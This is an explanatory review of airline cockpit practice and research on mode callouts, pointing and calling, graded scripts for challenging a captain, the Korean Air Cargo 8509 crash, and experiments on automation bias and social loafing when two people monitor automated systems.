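In an earlier experiment covered by Sarter's review, Diez and colleagues (2001) interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had been showing. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed and position well, but they could often say only that some mode was engaged, not which one. They had tended to look 200 to 300 milliseconds longer at the items they recalled correctly. Reading a mode label aloud might produce that longer look, but the experiment did not test callouts, and five pilots are too few to support firm conclusions.

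Eye-tracking data can also understate what pilots know. *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* points out that people can be aware of information they did not look at directly. For instance, a pilot might learn of a mode change from a colleague's callout, but an eye tracker would still record a miss. Researchers therefore need to ask pilots what they know, or watch what they do next, before concluding that a crew lost track of the autopilot.

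### Pointing and calling

Japanese train drivers point at each signal and say aloud what it shows. The best-known test of the practice is a 1994 laboratory experiment by Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute. People doing a simple task made about 2.4 errors per hundred actions when they neither pointed nor called, and about 0.4 when they did both.

That is a reduction of roughly 85 per cent, but the same effect cannot be assumed in a cockpit. The experiment used a simple task with a known correct answer, which tests whether people act on what they see. A pilot reading an annunciator has to decide whether the mode is right at that moment, and may be talking to a controller at the same time. The experiment also tested individuals, so it provides little evidence on whether the gesture helps a colleague.

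Pointing could still help a crew because the other pilot can see it. If the captain is on the radio when the autopilot captures the descent path to the runway, the first officer can point to the new label without interrupting. The Singapore policy recommends that crews "point and acknowledge" any air traffic control clearance. ACT ARC found no American airlines that had made pointing part of their written procedures, although individual pilots used it.

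In *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at one major airline. Several said they deliberately spoke modes aloud to stay alert, and one described the habit as "point and say". Others asked their colleague to verify every change to the flight management computer. Many had worked out these habits for themselves. One respondent complained that standard procedures didn't do enough and that some pilots never cross-checked.

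Experienced pilots in Bhana's survey found the habit worthwhile. Bhana collected their opinions and did not observe them flying, so the survey can't show that they catch more errors.

### Every change or only some

Airbus and Boeing both recommend announcing mode changes but leave the detailed procedure to the airline. One advantage of calling every change is that the rule is clear. Each pilot knows when to expect a call and can notice when one is missing. According to ACT ARC, crews in test trials were more aware of their modes when they called every change.

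Calling out every mode change becomes difficult on a busy flight. Flights in Björklund's experiment had about 35 mode changes each, so a crew that called and acknowledged every one would have spoken about 70 times in an hour, besides talking to controllers and running checklists. Airlines told a joint government and industry working group, which reported in 2013, that calling every change was a burden. Crews missed calls when they were busy, or skipped them on purpose, particularly near airports. Some airlines required a spoken exchange for every change, then dropped or reduced the requirement.

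The Flight Safety Foundation considers standard calls most important during these same busy periods. A busy pilot is more likely to miss a mode change and so needs a colleague's callout more. But the colleague is busy too, and telling crews to try harder would not give either of them more time.

At the other extreme, each pilot can be responsible for reading the annunciator silently. This adds no speech to a busy approach, but neither the other pilot nor an examiner can tell whether someone has made the check. ACT ARC suggests that airlines using this method might reserve it for changes the crew expects or has already briefed.

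The committee thinks a combination may work better than any single method. Crews would leave routine changes unspoken or point at them, and would call out unexpected changes and some expected ones at critical times, such as during a go-around. The pilots then know which modes should appear, but the aircraft is close to the ground and they have little time to correct an error.

Under a combined system that requires calls only for unexpected changes, silence could mean that the change was normal or that neither pilot saw it. Pilots also have to recognise a change as unexpected before they can call it, and in the 747 experiment they almost never did. Airlines that had adopted selective calls told the working group that their pilots needed extra training. The airlines were still assessing whether the calls worked.

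The most defensible compromise is a short list of compulsory calls tied to events that pilots can identify without judging whether a mode is normal. These events could include starting a go-around and coming within 1,000 feet of the cleared altitude. An airline could then let crews drop routine calls under pressure without leaving them to choose which calls matter. It would still need to observe flights to check whether pilots made the compulsory calls on time.

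Crews also need a way to catch up after an interruption. The FAA recommends that pilots discuss the state of the flight deck after any distraction, and that a pilot returning from a break get a formal briefing that includes the current modes. The returning pilot may have missed many callouts that nobody will repeat unless the procedure requires it.

### Saying the mode and understanding it

ACT ARC says that calling out modes "is not the primary concern of mode awareness". It puts more weight on knowing what a mode will do, anticipating the next mode and recognising the consequences if the wrong one appears.

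A correct call may not be enough, as an FAA example shows. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot holds a chosen rate of climb. At high altitude the engines have little power to spare, and if they cannot sustain that rate, the aircraft will lose speed as the autopilot continues to command the climb. The first officer could call "vertical speed" and the captain could confirm it, and both would have named the mode correctly while the aircraft slowed towards a stall.

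CAAS reports similar findings from a review by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US government and industry body. The team examined 50 cases in which pilots had trouble with automation and could not return the aircraft to its intended path promptly. In almost all of them, the crew did not understand what the automation was doing or did not know how to correct it. However, the review covered only cases that had gone wrong, so it would not have included flights where a callout alerted the crew early enough to prevent a deviation.

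Callouts are also useful because a pilot who understands every mode can still be looking at a chart when one changes. Pilots also differ in how well they understand the modes, and an airline can't observe this understanding on a routine flight, but a callout lets a colleague compare the two pilots' expectations. If the first officer says "vertical speed" and the captain expected Open Descent, they have discovered a disagreement, even if neither yet knows who is right.

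The Flight Safety Foundation found that missing standard calls were a factor in some approach and landing accidents and serious incidents between 1984 and 1997. A failure of crew resource management was a cause in 63 per cent of the 76 cases its task force studied in detail. That percentage covers much more than missing calls, so it is not an estimate of how many accidents better calls would have prevented.

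ACT ARC considers callouts effective when pilots think about what they are saying, but it disagrees with airlines that treat the spoken words as proof of awareness. Its first recommendation is to train pilots until they can predict how the modes will interact, and to use simulators to confront them with unexpected changes. An instructor could let the autopilot drop out of the intended mode during a descent and see whether the pilots notice, explain what the aircraft will do next, and restore the correct path.

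For the 747 pilots who looked directly at a wrong mode, training of that kind would have been more useful than a louder callout, but it would help less with a crew that never looks. To find out which problem it has, an airline could ask pilots in the simulator to predict the next mode before it appears. A pilot who predicts correctly but misses the change needs a better scan or a prompt from a colleague. A pilot who reads every label but cannot predict the next mode needs to learn how the system works.

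## Challenging a colleague and taking control

A pilot who sees the wrong mode appear still has to get the aircraft back on its path. If the other pilot is flying, the one who noticed has to speak up, check that the other pilot acts, and take over if they don't. The FAA's 2017 circular advises airlines to specify what a pilot should say, when, and how assertively, and when the pilot monitoring should take control.

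### From "1-dot high" to a go-around

The FAA's example is an approach to land. A scale marked with dots shows the pilots how far the aircraft is above or below the glidepath, the sloping path down to the runway. When the aircraft drifts high, the pilot monitoring calls "1-dot high", and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the glidepath. Under the two-challenge rule, the pilot monitoring takes control if two challenges in a row get no response and if the airline's procedures and the safety of the flight call for it. The pilot monitoring then says "I have control, going around" and climbs away.

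The call gives a reading that both pilots can check, which is easier to accept than a comment on someone's flying. The reply shows that the pilot flying heard the call and means to act. Silence could mean that this pilot is busy, missed the call or is incapacitated. Repeating the call helps to distinguish these cases, because a radio message can easily drown out the first call.

A pilot's reply to a challenge can also be wrong, so the pilot monitoring has to keep watching the glidepath after the pilot flying says "correcting". NTSB's *Preventing Rote Callouts* describes a Boeing 757 that ran off the end of a runway at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in 2010. The captain had called "deployed" out of habit when the speedbrakes, wing panels that help slow an aircraft after landing, had not come up. The FAA tells airlines to consider a takeover if the flight path is still wrong after two challenges, even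 if the pilot flying has answered both.

Pilots need standard wording for taking control because two pilots working the controls against each other could be worse than either one flying badly. Going around also spares the pilots from settling who was right while they are close to the ground. If the pilot monitoring was mistaken, the airline loses some time and fuel.

The pilot flying can also challenge the other pilot. At some airlines, when one pilot flies by hand, the other makes the selections on the autopilot panel. If the pilot flying notices that a mode is missing, the FAA suggests saying "approach mode still isn't armed – arm approach, please", which names both the error and the correction.

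Crews do not always follow written rules. Several of the crews Berman observed continued past the final gate when they should have gone around.

### Graded scripts

Many problems are less clear-cut than a dot on a scale. For these, instructors teach scripts that start politely and become more forceful. The four steps of one common script are probe, alert, challenge and emergency. Suppose a captain is flying a descent to 5,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. As the aircraft passes 6,500 feet, the first officer notices that no levelling mode is armed.

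| Step | What the first officer might say | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | "Are you expecting it to level off by itself?" | Lets the captain explain, or find the error without embarrassment |
| Alert | "No level-off mode is armed. We'll go through 5,000." | States the problem and what will follow from it |
| Challenge | "Captain, stop the descent at 5,000." | Asks for a specific action |
| Emergency | "I have control." | Stops asking and acts |

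Another script uses the phrases "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue". The choice of phrase shows how serious the speaker thinks the problem is, and a colleague with the same training should recognise "this is a safety issue" as a request to stop. The phrases are easy to remember and work in any profession. But they don't describe the problem, so the speaker has to add what is wrong and what to do about it. They also don't cover taking control, so a team needs a separate rule for what happens if the colleague doesn't stop after the last phrase.

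Both scripts take time. A first officer who speaks at 6,500 feet has a minute before the aircraft reaches 5,000, but one who notices at 5,400 feet has sixteen seconds, too little for four steps with a pause after each. Crews therefore need permission to start with the challenge, or even the takeover, when the aircraft is close to a limit.

### How captains and first officers phrase corrections

First officers tend to be fairly polite when they choose their own words. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) gave eight written incidents to 69 captains and 88 first officers, all men, from three American airlines. In each incident the other pilot was flying and had made a mistake, and the participants wrote down exactly what they would say.

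In one incident, the aircraft was heading for a thunderstorm. A command would be "Turn 30° right". A "crew obligation statement", such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", also specifies the action but presents it as something the crew has to do. A hint, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", mentions only the problem.

Captains mostly wrote commands and first officers mostly wrote hints. Fischer found the same contrast using narrower categories in *Variation in Crew Communication*. Commands made up 36 per cent of captains' requests and 10 per cent of first officers', while strong hints made up 11 per cent of captains' requests and 27 per cent of first officers'. In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer reports that first officers asked permission in 57 per cent of statements about their own actions, while captains announced what they were doing in 91 per cent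 of theirs.

Both ranks became more direct as the danger increased. First officers used crew obligation statements for 4 per cent of their requests in low-risk incidents and 16 per cent in high-risk ones, but even then they used hints most.

Rank mattered more than gender. About thirty American women pilots showed the same difference between captains and first officers, as did 376 pilots from three European countries, though the gap was smaller among the Europeans. In one of the European groups, first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

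Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots at a major American airline which wordings would best get them to do what the speaker wanted. Captains and first officers both rated crew obligation statements above commands, even in high-risk incidents. Adding a reason raised the ratings without making a request seem less direct. A first officer might therefore say, "There's a storm cell ahead, we need to turn right now."

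Captains also rated hints from first officers above commands from first officers, which complicates the case against hinting. But the researchers had defined an effective statement as one that suits the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate". A pleasant hint could score well on that definition and still leave the aircraft flying towards the storm. The participants also had time to compose their answers on paper, with no captain waiting to reply. The studies are better evidence of how pilots think they should speak than of what works in flight.

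Hints sometimes fail. Both the captain's colleagues on United 173 mentioned the fuel without telling him that his plan would not work. CASA's *Safety behaviours* (2019), a training booklet from Australia's aviation regulator, cites a take-off in a snowstorm in which the co-pilot was worried that the engines were not set to the right thrust but did not get the captain's attention. The aircraft stalled and crashed into a river.

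### Why people stay silent

Accident statistics support the obvious explanation, rank, less clearly than they seem to. The NTSB (1994) counted 119 errors by first officers in major accidents and classified 54 of them as failures to monitor or challenge. First officers made 77 per cent of all such errors by the crews, but they were the monitoring pilot on more than 80 per cent of the flights, so one would expect about that share from their role.

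It is more surprising that captains were flying so often, since pilots usually alternate. Becker, in *Flight Crew Teamwork and Decision-Making*, also found that the captain was flying in most of the serious events studied from 2000 to 2020. First officers may be less willing or able to stop a captain's mistake than captains are to stop a first officer's. Captains may also choose to fly when the weather is bad or something has gone wrong, which would produce the same pattern even if both ranks monitored equally well.

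Politeness is another reason. Fischer and Orasanu tested the theory that people become less direct when a correction would embarrass the listener. Pilots generally did not. In low-risk incidents, American first officers were more direct about a captain's major errors than about minor ones. When the risk was high, however, they became less direct about the errors that would embarrass the captain most. If they do the same in flight, captains will find some of the most important warnings the hardest to understand.

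A first officer may also be unsure whether they have read the situation correctly. This doubt is often reasonable, because the captain usually has more experience and may know something the first officer doesn't. A probe allows for it, since the first officer can ask whether a levelling mode is armed without being certain that the captain is wrong.

Automation can add to a first officer's doubt. If the captain and a computer agree, a first officer who objects has to contradict both. Skitka's students often followed an automated aid even when more reliable instruments contradicted it. A first officer might likewise see a conflicting reading and assume the captain's display is more reliable.

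### Korean Air Cargo 8509

On the evening of 22 December 1999, a Korean Air Boeing 747 freighter took off from London Stansted for Milan with a faulty attitude indicator in front of the captain. This instrument shows whether the nose is up or down and how far the wings are banked. The captain's showed the nose position correctly but always showed the wings as level.

The first officer's indicator took its data from a different unit, and a standby indicator had its own gyroscope. The aircraft also compared the two pilots' displays automatically, according to *Boeing 747-2B5F, HL-7451* (2000), from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. If the displays differed by four degrees for more than a second, lights and a warning horn came on.

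The crew on the previous flight had handled the same fault well. When the warning came on during a turn, the captain compared his display with the other two, realised that his was wrong and gave control to the first officer. He also restored his display by switching it to another data source. That flight had left in daylight with a visible horizon. The crew reported the fault, but engineers at Stansted worked on a connector unrelated to it.

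The next crew took off in the dark and entered cloud at about 400 feet. The warning sounded twice during the climb, and neither pilot mentioned it. They were discussing the captain's distance reading, which he needed to judge when to turn. He then began a left turn, and the warning sounded a third time. His display still showed level wings, so he kept turning the control wheel to the left.

The flight engineer did speak up, according to the AAIB's final report of 2003. He first remarked in Korean that the bank was not responding, probably because he was looking at the captain's display. Four seconds later he called "Bank, bank", and he then tried to draw attention to the standby indicator. The captain did not respond to these warnings and instead asked the first officer to get headings from the controller. The aircraft hit the ground less than a minute after take-off, banked almost 90 degrees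 to the left, and all four people on board died.

The first officer acknowledged a change of radio frequency but never mentioned the bank. The AAIB could not determine whether other duties had distracted him from his instruments or whether he had seen the problem but felt unable to raise it. He had 73 hours on the 747, compared with the captain's 8,495. The captain had also criticised him several times before take-off, and the investigators thought this helped discourage the rest of the crew from speaking up.

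The AAIB suggested that the captain's experience might have worked against him. Pilots learn to believe their instruments, and he had probably never had an attitude indicator fail. But he also ignored signs on his own side of the cockpit, including a display that showed the nose dropping further than he would ever have seen in an airliner.

From a call of "bank", the captain could tell that the angle was excessive, but not that his display was wrong or which way to roll. "Your attitude indicator has failed, roll right" would have given him both pieces of information. To say that with confidence, a colleague would have needed to compare all three indicators, two of which should have agreed with each other and differed from the captain's.

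The two-challenge rule would have been harder to apply here than on the landing approach the FAA describes. The last turn gave the first officer only about twenty seconds to make two challenges, wait for a response and take over. He could not go around, so he would have had to roll the aircraft level himself, trusting his own display over the captain's. Because he was so new to the aircraft, the airline's rules let him fly only in an emergency.

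Korean Air later added simulator training in instrument failures and in handing over control when they occur. The earlier programme had not included practice with unreliable attitude displays. The airline had a written procedure for comparing the three indicators, but pilots did not have to carry it out from memory.

### Training people to speak up

Investigators have long asked airlines to train junior pilots in assertiveness. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain about continuing a difficult approach, the NTSB asked for role-playing or simulator exercises. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the recommendation also called for teaching captains a leadership style that supports such challenges.

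In a dissertation analysing data from 1,600 experienced pilots at a leading American airline, Perkins also argues for training in interpersonal skills to reduce "self-silencing". Some of the most direct experiments on speaking up come from medicine, where anaesthetists work in a similar hierarchy and already train in simulators. According to a post on the medical blog KevinMD (2013), they also teach the two-challenge rule, which they adapted from aviation.

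Two studies found benefits from teaching residents (doctors in specialist training) to challenge colleagues. Pian-Smith, Simon and Minehart found that instruction improved how residents spoke up to other physicians in simulated obstetric cases. In *Challenging authority during an emergency*, Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie (2017) taught one group of anaesthesia residents specific ways to challenge a supervisor's decision and gave another group general teamwork training. The first group performed better in a simulated emergency. Because both groups received some teaching, the result suggests that these strategies helped beyond any benefit from attending a course.

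*Improving anesthesiologists' ability to speak up in the operating room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2015) describes a randomised experiment that tested a workshop for practising anaesthetists at a simulation centre in Boston between 2008 and 2011. The scenarios required participants to speak up to a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist. The workshop did not improve their speaking-up behaviour.

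The results might differ because residents have less settled habits than specialists, or because the teaching or the person they had to challenge was different. The experiments changed several things at once, so they cannot show which of these mattered. After a lesson on challenging supervisors, residents may also guess why a simulated supervisor is making an odd decision, and speak up more readily than they would at work.

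In *Power and conflict*, Friedman, Hayter and Everett (2015) had an attending anaesthetist (a senior specialist) make wrong decisions in a simulated airway emergency, behaving hierarchically with some residents and inclusively with others. They found no significant difference in how likely the residents were to speak up. One short encounter may not change what residents have learned to expect from their seniors, so this is weak evidence against training captains to be more approachable. But it is a reason not to rely on a captain's approachability alone.

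### Noticing the error and saying so

Assertiveness training can help only with errors that somebody has noticed. The FAA likewise says that a pilot cannot intervene before recognising the problem. Suppose a first officer notices 10 per cent of a certain kind of error and mentions 60 per cent of those, so that the captain hears of 6 per cent of the errors. If training raises the share mentioned to 90 per cent, the captain still hears of only 9 per cent. If the first officer notices 80 per cent of the errors, the same training raises the share the captain hears of from 48 to 72 per cent.

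When a mode label is wrong, the main difficulty seems to be noticing it. Training in speaking up would have helped the 747 pilots in Sarter's experiment very little, because they almost never recognised the wrong labels they looked at. On United 173, by contrast, a clearer warning might have changed the outcome.

Instructors can test a first officer's willingness to challenge the captain separately from the ability to detect errors. To test willingness, they can have the captain make an obvious mistake, such as continuing an approach far outside the limits. To test detection, they can make the error harder to see, pause the simulator and ask each pilot to write down anything that looks wrong. A first officer who writes down the error but has not mentioned it needs practice in challenging the captain, while one who misses it needs to learn where to look and what the reading should be.

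## Instructing crews to verify automation: the experiments

The easiest way to get pilots to check the automation is to tell them to. A briefing takes a few minutes, and an on-screen reminder takes little effort. Psychologists working with NASA tested both methods on students and airline crews, and examined whether having a second person made automation bias less likely.

### Three briefings and a prompt

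The second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA used 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same desktop flight task as the aided students in the first experiment. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, for example by reporting that a gauge was in the red zone when it wasn't.

In each pair, the experimenters picked one student at random to be the pilot and made the other the co-pilot. They told both students that they were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot worked the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for radio and navigation work.

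All the students heard that the aid was highly reliable but could make mistakes, and that the gauges and map were always right. The rest of the briefing varied.

| Briefing | What the experimenters told the students | Wrong directives followed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could verify | You can check the aid's directives against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| Must verify | You must check every directive | 3.31 |
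| Automation bias | You must check every directive; people rely too much on such aids, which leads to omission and commission errors, and here is how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

Students who learned about automation bias followed about a third fewer wrong directives than those told they could verify the automation, but they still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. No briefing significantly changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Neither the prompt nor the second person significantly affected either kind of error.

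A 1998 conference abstract says instead that the training reduced omission errors, but this is probably a slip. The report to NASA gives the group averages for commission errors and says that training had no effect on omissions. The journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), agrees with the report.

The statistics for commission errors also need a correction. The significance test divides the variation between the groups' averages by the variation within the groups. The NASA report gives the result as 12.80, which would be overwhelming evidence that the briefings differed. But the averages and spreads printed beside it give only about 3.8, assuming 32 individuals or pairs in each group. (The variation between groups, before the division, comes to about 12.6, so someone may have copied the wrong number.)

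A value of 3.8 is still significant, and the automation bias briefing still did better than the could-verify briefing. Its advantage over the must-verify briefing (2.59 errors against 3.31) could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some reason to think a fuller briefing helps, but it can't show that explaining automation bias adds anything to a plain order to check.

### Why the prompt could not catch omissions

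The "Verify" prompt could not prevent omission errors because it appeared beside directives, and an omission error happens when the aid gives no directive. The order to check every directive didn't cover these cases either. Only the students given the automation bias briefing were told to keep watching the gauges when the aid gave no directive, and they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else.

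Checking a directive is easier to remember because the directive is the cue. A student reads "gauge in red zone" and looks at the gauge, but has no such cue when the aid misses an event. In this task, a gauge that entered the red zone went back to normal after ten seconds if nobody pressed a button, so a student who looked every fifteen seconds would miss some events. Students also had to attend to the joystick constantly.

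The students had only a general instruction to stay alert, with no equivalent of the "one thousand to go" call, which gives pilots a fixed moment to check.

For commission errors, the prompt at least came at the right moment, but it appeared with correct directives as well as wrong ones, so students could not use it to tell which ones to doubt. In Skitka's first experiment, 94 per cent of the aid's directives were correct, so a student who checked every time would find nothing wrong in about sixteen checks out of seventeen, and might reasonably start to ignore the prompt.

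Users would learn much more from a prompt that appeared only when the aid and the gauges disagreed, but even that may not be enough. The Korean Air freighter's warning horn worked this way, and the pilots did not respond to it.

### What independence would have predicted

The lack of any benefit from a second person is more surprising than the failure of the prompt. Taking individuals and pairs together, the students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events (31 per cent) and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives (54 per cent). If two people erred at those rates independently of each other, and one of them getting it right were enough, we could multiply:

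- Both would miss an unannounced event 0.31 × 0.31, or about 10 per cent, of the time.
- Both would accept a wrong directive 0.54 × 0.54, or about 29 per cent, of the time.

If the two members of a pair erred independently, they would together make about 0.6 omission errors out of six opportunities instead of 1.85, and 1.8 commission errors instead of 3.25. These figures only illustrate the effect of independence, because the averages of 1.85 and 3.25 already include pairs. Skitka does not give separate averages for pairs and individuals.

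The experiment was large enough to detect roughly the benefit expected if two crew members caught errors independently. With 48 pairs, 48 individuals and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, a difference of about three-quarters of an error would have been statistically significant, and independence implies a difference of well over one error. But the experiment would probably have missed a benefit as small as one error prevented in every two crews.

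Engineers make the same calculation for machine components. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey point out in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016) that people violate the assumption of independence because each person knows that someone else is doing the same job.

The student pairs also broke other assumptions behind the calculation. It treats both people as equally good monitors, but one was steering and the other was doing sums. It also assumes that an error is avoided if either person notices it, but a co-pilot who noticed a red gauge had to tell the pilot, who then had to find the right button, all within ten seconds. If a directive was wrong, the co-pilot had to object before the pilot obeyed it.

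Two equally attentive people who never influenced each other could still miss the same things, because some events are harder to notice than others. Suppose everyone catches the easy half of the events and misses the hard half. Each person then misses 50 per cent. Multiplying those rates gives an expected miss rate of 25 per cent for a pair, but the pair will actually miss 50 per cent.

A shared aid can create exactly this pattern, because the same silence or the same wrong directive affects both people.

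### The false engine fire

Airline pilots have years of training in cross-checking, and their jobs depend on it, whereas students in a laboratory have little reason to care whether a simulated gauge is in the red. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the old dials. The pilots flew simulated flights alone, with similar opportunities for error.

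Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the most striking of these events. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing for the flight, they were reminded that five indicators besides the central alerting system could show an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, and nearly all the pilots shut the engine down.

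In a questionnaire after the flight, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They therefore did not defend the shutdown, though one could do so on the grounds that ignoring a real fire may be much worse than losing a healthy engine. They knew the rule and had just heard a reminder of the evidence they needed, so another briefing on the same point would not have told them anything new.

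Many of these pilots may have believed they had followed the rule. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. The researchers called this phantom memory. For example, a pilot might recall that the engine temperature had also been rising, although the gauge had stayed normal.

The false memory could have formed during the emergency, in which case the pilot acted on evidence that seemed real. It could also have formed afterwards, when someone asked for an explanation and the pilot filled in the usual signs of a fire. We cannot tell which from the pilots' accounts. In either case, pilots' own reports are a poor measure of whether they verified a warning.

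For the same reason, a crew would do better to read out a value than to say "checked". The other pilot can compare "Number one temperature normal" with the gauge, and a cockpit recording would preserve it. The words could still be wrong or automatic, as the captain's "deployed" was at Jackson Hole, but an investigator could compare them with the instrument data.

Aviation Today also mentions a separate study in which the equipment seemed to influence whether pilots shut down an engine. Only 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut it down, compared with 75 per cent of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's state automatically. Airlines with such equipment may need much more than a warning in the manual to offset its effect.

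### Failing to look, or trusting the wrong source

The pilots who shut down the engine might not have looked at the other indicators, or they might have looked and believed the alert anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying a twin-engined airliner. In the scenario, they hear a bang and smell smoke. The flight computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. The experimenters made sure that each student understood both recommendations, then asked which engine they would shut down.

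Each student answered eighteen versions of the question. Skitka varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and whether the nearest airport was close or far. The students mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. The distance to the airport made no difference.

The average conceals two groups of students, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. Skitka took this as a sign of important differences between people, but we would also expect it if all the students followed the more reliable source and differed only in how they broke ties. A student who did this and sided with the computer in every tie would choose the computer twelve times out of eighteen, which is where one of the two peaks lies. The other peak is where a student who sided with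 the gauges in every tie would be.

Skitka concluded that commission errors in the flight task probably came from failing to check the other sources, since people weighed the evidence sensibly once they saw it. That inference is reasonable, but the students had plenty of time and knew exactly how reliable each source was, unlike a pilot responding to a fire warning.

The inference is also hard to reconcile with the results of the briefing experiment. If the students' problem was not checking, an order to check every directive should have fixed it, but the must-verify group still followed 55 per cent of the wrong ones. They may have ignored the order when the joystick task became demanding, or glanced at the gauge without taking in what it showed, as the 747 pilots did with the wrong mode labels. Cymek and colleagues note that the experiment did not directly measure how individuals monitored,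 so we can't tell which happened.

### Airline crews

*Aircrews and automation bias* (Mosier, 2001) reports an experiment with professional two-person crews in a simulated cockpit. It tested explicit training about automation bias and a display prompt to verify automated information. Neither had any detectable effect, and the crews remained prone to automation bias.

The false engine fire was used again, and pilots again remembered signs of a fire that were not there. A second pilot can correct this kind of mistake by saying "I don't see any other sign of a fire", but one who misremembers the same cues will confirm the error instead. Callouts have a similar problem when both pilots repeat an altitude that they expect to see.

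The experiment provides weaker evidence about the value of a second pilot than its title, a question about "the advantages of teamwork", might suggest. Skitka reports that the NASA simulation used only two-person crews, with no matching group of solo pilots. Mosier therefore had to compare the crews with people from earlier studies, who may have differed in experience or faced different events. The comparison shows that errors persisted in crews, but not precisely how many errors the second pilot prevented.

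The strongest predictors of a crew's performance were how well it had done on a control flight and how important the event was. Crews seem to differ in fairly stable ways and to save some of their attention for important events. These findings are more encouraging than the null result for training. An airline might gain more from finding out which crews check poorly on ordinary flights, and why, than from giving every crew the same training.

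Several things may explain why training reduced commission errors among students but not among professionals. Airline pilots have often been told to cross-check, so the briefing may have taught them less. Their habits are also older and more practised, and they flew a more realistic task with different events. The student result may also have been partly luck, since the evidence looks much weaker after the statistical correction.

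### Later experiments on pairs

Researchers in Berlin later asked whether people check automation less when someone else is checking it too. Participants worked on a simulated chemical plant instead of an aircraft. They had to order chemicals by doing mental arithmetic, change the coolant by opening valves in the right sequence, and check an automated system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers.

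For each chamber, the system might report "temperature high" and propose lowering the temperature. To verify that diagnosis, the participant had to click on two readings. The researchers could therefore count exactly how often participants checked, which was not possible in Skitka's experiment.

In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 36 people each monitored 144 of these diagnoses over about 48 minutes. Some were solely responsible for checking them. Others believed they shared the job with the person at the next desk and the researchers would judge only the pair's joint performance. A partition separated the partners, and they were not allowed to talk.

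| | Diagnoses fully checked, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Either or both partners | 125 | 87% |

People with a partner each checked significantly less than people working alone. Together, the pair checked somewhat more than one person alone, but not significantly more, and most of that lead came in the first eight minutes. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more often, while people with partners checked slightly less.

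If both partners had checked as often as people working alone, and had chosen independently which diagnoses to check, the pair would have covered about 137 of the 144. At the partners' actual, lower rate, independent choices would have covered about 120, close to the 125 that the pairs achieved. The pairs fell short because each partner checked less, and there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses. One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share responsibility for a task.

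Because the automated system never failed in this experiment, the experiment measured checking but not error detection. The result for the pair is also uncertain, because 36 people are too few to rule out a modest advantage. But other experiments by the Berlin researchers included failures and found much the same pattern. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), people who shared the job checked less and were more likely to miss an unexpected failure. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two more experiments, in which people who shared the job found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' results were combined, the pairs did no better than one person.

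In the 2018 experiments, the researchers told some participants to expect feedback on their own performance afterwards. These participants checked about as carefully as people working alone, and a team advantage appeared. Manzey and colleagues had already found that expected feedback reduced the effect of having a partner.

In the Berlin experiments, the promise of feedback brought people with a partner back up to the level of people without one, but it need not raise anyone above that level. This is compatible with the earlier study by Mosier and colleagues, in which making some pilots more accountable for their performance did not significantly change how well they did. Those pilots flew alone, so they had no partner to leave the checking to.

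Feeling responsible may matter more than being formally held accountable. The solo pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Among the aided students in Skitka's first experiment, those who said the aid let them shift responsibility onto it made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66 (1 would be perfect). Both findings are based on self-reports. The students answered after the session, so some may have been describing how much they had relied on the aid.

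A sense of responsibility also doesn't guarantee attention. According to The Psychologist, people who inspected items alongside a robot believed they had taken responsibility for the task but looked for defects less attentively than people working alone.

Airline pilots differ from the Berlin pairs in ways that could make them better or worse at checking automation. They can talk to each other, so one pilot can report an error and the other can act on it. One of them is assigned to monitor. If the procedure requires a callout or pointing, each can also notice when the other skips a check. But they spend hours with automation that almost never fails, and after an ordinary flight nobody tells them how often they failed to check it.

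Individual feedback would be fairly easy to add to simulator sessions. Instead of grading the crew as a unit, an instructor could record which pilot looked at which instrument and tell each pilot what they had missed. The Berlin experiments suggest that the pilots would have to know about the feedback beforehand, because it was the expectation of feedback that changed how people monitored.

### Can instruction prevent automation bias?

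The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". If "prevented" means eliminated, the experiments on briefings support this. Students given the most effective briefing still followed more than two in five wrong directives, and the professional crews did not measurably improve.

If the sentence means that training makes no difference, it goes too far. Skitka's fuller briefing did reduce commission errors, and a reduction of a third would be well worth having for an airline that already has to brief its crews, provided it lasted. The students took the test right after the briefing and a short practice session, whereas a pilot might meet a false warning months after the course.

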